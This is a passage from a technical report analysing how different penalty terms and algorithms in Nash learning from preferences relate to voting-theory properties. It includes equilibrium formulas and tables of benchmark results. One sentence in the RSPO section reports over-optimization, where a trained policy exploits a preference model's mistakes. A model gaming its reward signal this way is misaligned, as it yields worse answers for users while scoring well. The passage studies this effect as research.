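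(Mπ)(y) = 2τ(1 − 1/lift(y)).

The right side is always below 2τ, so no response can beat this equilibrium by 2τ or more, even one that is extremely rare under μ. The bound for ordinary KL, by contrast, is useless for long texts. However, forward KL penalizes the model for dropping responses it used to give but barely penalizes it for adding new ones, so it gives little protection against strange texts that a faulty preference model overrates. It also makes every response, including bad ones, keep at least 2τ/(1 + 2τ) of its reference probability, or 1.6% at τ = 0.008.

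A fourth option is squared Euclidean distance, Σ (π(y) − μ(y))². Under this penalty a Condorcet winner gets probability one whenever τ is at most m/8, wherever it starts. The table shows the equilibrium probability of a 60–40 favourite in a two-way vote at τ = 0.008:

| penalty | starts at one in a million | starts at 1% | starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 21% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| chi-squared | under 0.001% | 7% | 100% |
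| forward KL | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| squared Euclidean | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same τ doesn't mean the same caution under different penalties, so the rows are best compared by how much the starting probability matters.

### Duplicates and compromises

Squared Euclidean distance looks best in that table, but it fails with duplicates. In the 60–40 vote for blue at τ = 0.1, with an even reference policy, blue gets 75%. If two equally good wordings of red split red's reference probability, blue gets 83%, and with ten wordings it gets 95%. Taking a quarter of the probability from one response adds 1/16 to the squared distance, but taking it from two responses in equal parts adds only 1/32, so suppressing an answer with many wordings incurs a smaller penalty.

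No f-divergence has this problem. Tied clones that split a reference probability are harmless under all of them, as they are under KL. The clones have the same margin against π, so they have the same slope and therefore the same lift, t. Together they contribute Σ μ(y) f(t) = μ(B) f(t) to the penalty, exactly what a single response with their total reference probability, μ(B), would contribute.

The problem with the Euclidean penalty is severe for language models. If neither policy gives any text a probability above one in a million, the squared distance between them is at most two in a million, even if they have no text in common. The penalty then barely restrains the model.

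Clones that don't tie remain a problem for every penalty here. Population consistency holds for any fixed convex penalty, so by the characterization theorem composition consistency must fail unless the rule returns maximal lotteries. How it fails can depend on the penalty. Under KL, a component divides its probability as if the penalty were 1/q times as strong, where q is the component's equilibrium probability. Under chi-squared, the factor is 1/μ(B), so how well the model words an answer depends on how common the answer was before training rather than on how well it does in the vote.

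The pull toward compromises also survives a change of f-divergence. In the earlier vote over c, d and e, the Condorcet winner c trailed d under a strong penalty because the unpopular e was still common. With an even reference policy, c and d have equal lifts only if they have equal margins, which happens when e has probability 1/9, whatever f is. Only the τ at which this happens changes, from 0.180 under KL to 0.125 under chi-squared. More generally, for any smooth f, a strong penalty gives

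lift(y) − 1 ≈ (Mμ)(y)/(2τ f″(1)),

so responses gain in the order of their Borda scores against μ. Developers can't avoid the Borda limit by choosing another f-divergence of this kind.

### What happens when developers try them

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared several penalties in actual training. Its method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization, adds a penalty of the developer's choice to the loss of SPPO, a self-play algorithm that has no such penalty. The main experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used about 60,000 prompts, with preferences from PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters.

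The first results column below gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more variety. All results are from the third round of training.

| penalty | win rate | self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
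| KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL plus forward KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The best penalty also raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 50.5% to 51.8% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Forward KL made answers shorter, which is partly why the combination did well on a length-corrected score. Longer training didn't close the gap. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, its win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while the average answer grew from 2,051 to 3,402 characters. They attribute the decline to over-optimization, in which the policy exploits the preference model's mistakes.

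These experiments measure quality and variety and don't test any axiom. The chi-squared result is also weak evidence about exact Condorcet consistency, because a language model's output layer never gives a text probability zero. The convergence proof requires the penalty to curve at least as sharply as entropy does. The paper names forward KL as the only penalty in its experiments that fails this condition, but chi-squared fails it too, because its slope at zero is finite while entropy's is infinite. This finite slope lets chi-squared drop losing responses, but it also means the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

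### Which equilibrium each algorithm aims at

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm keeps the reference policy μ fixed. At each step, it improves the current policy against an opponent that blends that policy with μ. As the step size shrinks, the opponent approaches the current policy, and the algorithm converges to the penalized equilibrium π.

INPO, short for Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, belongs with Nash-MD, even though its name suggests a moving target. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use two KL terms. One holds the next policy close to the current one to keep training stable, and the other holds it close to μ. In this report's notation, with step size η, the update is

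π_next(y) ∝ μ(y)^(ητ) π_now(y)^(1−ητ) exp(ηP(y,π_now)).

Setting the two policies equal and raising both sides to the power 1/(ητ) gives the fixed-point equation for μ and τ. INPO therefore has the same axiomatic properties as any other algorithm that reaches that equilibrium. Its practical advantage is that it learns directly from individual comparisons, without estimating each response's average win rate.

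Two other algorithms aim to solve the unpenalized game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves a penalized game for a set number of steps, makes the resulting policy the new reference policy, and repeats. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach and can use INPO for each penalized game. Both papers prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the unpenalized game, which is a maximal lottery.

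SPPO also targets the equilibrium of the unpenalized game, but only the average of its successive policies is guaranteed to converge. The latest policy can circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. Liu and colleagues show this with a cycle of three responses in which the majorities are 90%, 90% and 80%. SPPO and two related methods moved away from the equilibrium, INPO settled at a constant distance from it, and COMAL reached it. Convergence of the latest policy matters in practice because keeping dozens of language models to average them takes a lot of storage.

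### A moving reference policy, round by round

With two responses, each round adds m/2τ to the log-odds, by the two-response formula. Take a 60–40 favourite that starts at 1%, with τ = 0.1:

| rounds | probability of the favourite |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

After k rounds, the policy is exactly the one you would get with a fixed reference policy and a penalty of τ/k. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, even in algorithms that have no penalty. For example, after t exact steps of size η from μ, SPPO's policy is the penalized best reply to the average of its past opponents, with strength 1/(ηt).

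In votes of any size, each round multiplies a Condorcet winner's odds by at least exp(m/2τ), so k rounds multiply them by at least exp(km/2τ), and its probability approaches one. COMAL's main convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a maximal lottery that gives every response positive probability, which excludes votes with a Condorcet winner. But the first round is the ordinary penalized equilibrium and has all the same failures, including that a Condorcet loser can gain probability.

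In cycles, k rounds at τ are no longer the same as one round at τ/k. In the colour cycle with a reference policy of 80% red, 10% blue and 10% green:

| | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| one round at τ = 0.05 | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| two rounds at τ = 0.05 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| one round at τ = 0.025 | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The divergence of the maximal lottery from the policy, KL(p‖π), falls from 0.51 nats at the start to 0.13 and then 0.03. Liu and colleagues prove that it never rises, for any τ. But the second policy is 0.68 nats from μ, further than the maximal lottery, which is 0.51 nats away. With a fixed reference policy, the equilibrium is never further from μ than a maximal lottery is. With a moving reference policy, the policy can be further away, which matters to a developer who trusts the preference model only near μ.

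The original reference policy also continues to affect the result after any number of rounds. In the earlier vote, red and blue tie, everyone prefers red to green, and blue beats green narrowly, say by 51–49. If μ gives red 60% and the other two 20% each, a vanishing penalty with a fixed reference policy gives red 75%. With a moving reference policy, red gains on blue in every round as long as green has positive probability. If τ is large and there are many rounds, red ends up with almost 80%. So when the reference policy moves, the limit isn't always the maximal lottery closest to μ.

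Moving the reference policy achieves Condorcet consistency in the limit but, like a vanishing penalty, loses exact population consistency. For example, two groups with opposite colour cycles each end with a policy that gives each colour probability one third, but the policy for their union stays at μ.

Tied clones remain harmless because they are harmless in each round. Composition consistency is restored for components that keep a positive probability, but only partly for those that lose. In the 60–40 vote against red, where 90% of people prefer one of red's two equally likely wordings, red disappears before the better wording gains much on the other. Over any number of rounds, the odds of the better wording over the other rise by a factor of at most 16.

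### Strengths used in practice

Munos and colleagues report τ directly and chose 0.008. Liu and colleagues report the inverse of the step size and set τ to one third of it. They searched inverse step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, and INPO did best at 0.002, or τ ≈ 0.0007. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, performance collapsed after six iterations, and training remained stable only at an inverse step size of about 0.1, or τ ≈ 0.033. In Tang and colleagues' loss, τ is the penalty weight divided by twice the step size, so their KL weight of 0.5 is not a τ of 0.5.

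The two INPO settings give a majority favourite very different probabilities. A 60–40 favourite that starts at 1% probability reaches only 17% at τ = 0.033, but should be almost certain at τ = 0.0007. The weakly penalized model, stopped after six iterations, won 87% of comparisons against the strongly penalized model after eighteen.

On Llama, COMAL used the weak setting for its first six iterations and the strong one for the next twelve. On Qwen2.5-7B, where training stayed stable, it used the weak setting throughout. Both runs replaced the reference policy every six iterations. COMAL beat the best INPO model in 64% of comparisons on Llama and 58% on Qwen. The Llama result would be odd if training matched the exact updates for these values of τ. In a two-way vote, six exact steps at the weak setting would multiply the odds of a 60–40 favourite by e^137, and the twelve later steps would add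 only about 4% to the shift in log-odds. Real training evidently moves the policy much less than exact updates would, so we can infer little from a nominal τ about how close a model is to its equilibrium.

INPO's own ablation has a similar complication. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three iterations with and without the penalty toward μ:

| source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 without, with KL | Arena-Hard without, with KL |
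|---|---|---|
| reward model | 35.4%, 37.6% | 33.6%, 34.7% |
| preference model | 41.6%, 42.6% | 36.5%, 37.8% |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical prompts. The penalty helps slightly, but this hardly tests a penalized equilibrium against a maximal lottery, because both versions are anchored to μ, the one with the penalty a little more firmly. According to Liu and colleagues, INPO sets ητ to 1/3. With that setting, in a two-way vote, three exact steps without the penalty end exactly at the penalized equilibrium for τ, and three steps with it end at the equilibrium for 1.4τ.

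In Wang and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, a reference policy that moved clearly outperformed a fixed one. Their main experiment trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers. After three rounds, the new model's answers won 79.5% of comparisons with the original's and lost 9.6%, with GPT-4o as the judge.

The choice of judge probably explains some of the disagreement. The preference model that judged COMAL's large wins also supplied its training signal, so those wins can't reveal over-optimization. With GPT-4 as judge, COMAL scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval against 51.6% for INPO, and 41.3% on Arena-Hard against 43.8% for a simpler iterative method. Tang and colleagues trained on a small preference model and used a stronger outside judge, a setting with more errors for an anchor to guard against.

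### When is the result a maximal lottery?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries "and thus inherit" their beneficial properties. Their theorem covers the game without a KL term, and their experiments set the KL coefficient to zero. They also made a tenth of every training batch a uniform sample of the three colour words, so that no colour could be too rare at the start to be discovered. These choices removed both ways in which a reference policy could have affected the result, so the experiments confirm only what happens without an anchor.

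The claim holds for Nash-MD and INPO only in the limit of small τ, and it holds for Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL in the limit of many rounds. For SPO, the self-play algorithm in the colour experiments, only the average of its iterates is guaranteed to approach a maximal lottery.

Even a good approximation satisfies some axioms more closely than others. Suppose no response beats a policy by more than ε, and a Condorcet winner c beats every other response by at least m. Always answering c then beats the policy by at least m(1 − π(c)), so π(c) must be at least 1 − ε/m. With ε = 0.01, this guarantees c a probability of at least 95% if it wins 60–40, but only 50% if it wins 51–49. The guarantee is weaker still inside a component with total probability q. Moving probability among the component's members changes the overall margin by q² times the internal margin, so the model's wording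 could lose to a better one by as much as ε/q². If the model gives an answer 10% of the time, ε = 0.01 guarantees nothing about its wording.

### Sampling as an anchor

A developer can also solve the unpenalized game on a random shortlist of responses. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which needs no training. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the reference policy, compares every pair with a preference model, and uses a linear program to compute the maximal lottery over the N responses. A second algorithm replaces the linear program with self-play updates that take less compute. In experiments on three datasets, both methods substantially improved on the base model, and on a summarization dataset they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

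Within the sample, all the properties of maximal lotteries hold for the preference model's margins. A Condorcet winner among the N responses is always the output, whether it wins by 51–49 or unanimously, and a response that everyone ranks below another sampled response never is. The properties can fail over the full set of responses only because the sample misses some of them. A response enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − μ(y))^N, which is at most Nμ(y), so no lift can exceed N. A Condorcet winner that starts at 1% needs 459 draws, and about 105,000 pairwise comparisons, to have a 99% chance of being the output. One that starts at one in a million needs 4.6 million draws. As with chi-squared, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to 1/μ(y) rather than to its logarithm.

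Hosseini and colleagues prove that no response beats the result by more than 3εC once N is at least 4C log(2/ε). Here ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs drawn from μ, and C is the largest average lift any policy can have. A policy that always gives the rarest response reaches this maximum, so C is one divided by the smallest reference probability. If the rarest response has probability 1% and ε is 0.001, about 3,000 draws guarantee a margin of at most 0.3. For long texts C is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing, although the method may still do well among the *kinds* of answer that μ produces often.

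Best-of-Nash, averaged over random samples, is a voting rule, and it handles duplicates better than the KL penalty does. Suppose several wordings of red split red's reference probability. The chance that the sample contains some wording of red is unchanged, and the number of red clones in the sample does not affect blue's probability under maximal lotteries. Blue's overall probability therefore stays the same even if people strongly prefer one wording, whereas under KL it rose from 73% to 75%. Composition consistency still fails, because a sample from all the options usually contains fewer wordings of red than a sample of the same size from red's wordings alone.

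Population consistency fails too. Let N = 2, with an even reference policy over three colours. In the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, each colour beats one rival and loses to the other, so each has a probability of one third. A second group has the reverse cycle with unequal margins: 40% rank red, green, blue, 20% rank green, blue, red, and 40% rank blue, red, green. It also gives each colour one third. But when the two groups are combined with equal weight, red beats both rivals, and its probability rises to 5/9. The penalized equilibrium would have kept all three colours at one third only if both groups had produced that lottery under the penalty, and the second group doesn't because its margins are unequal.
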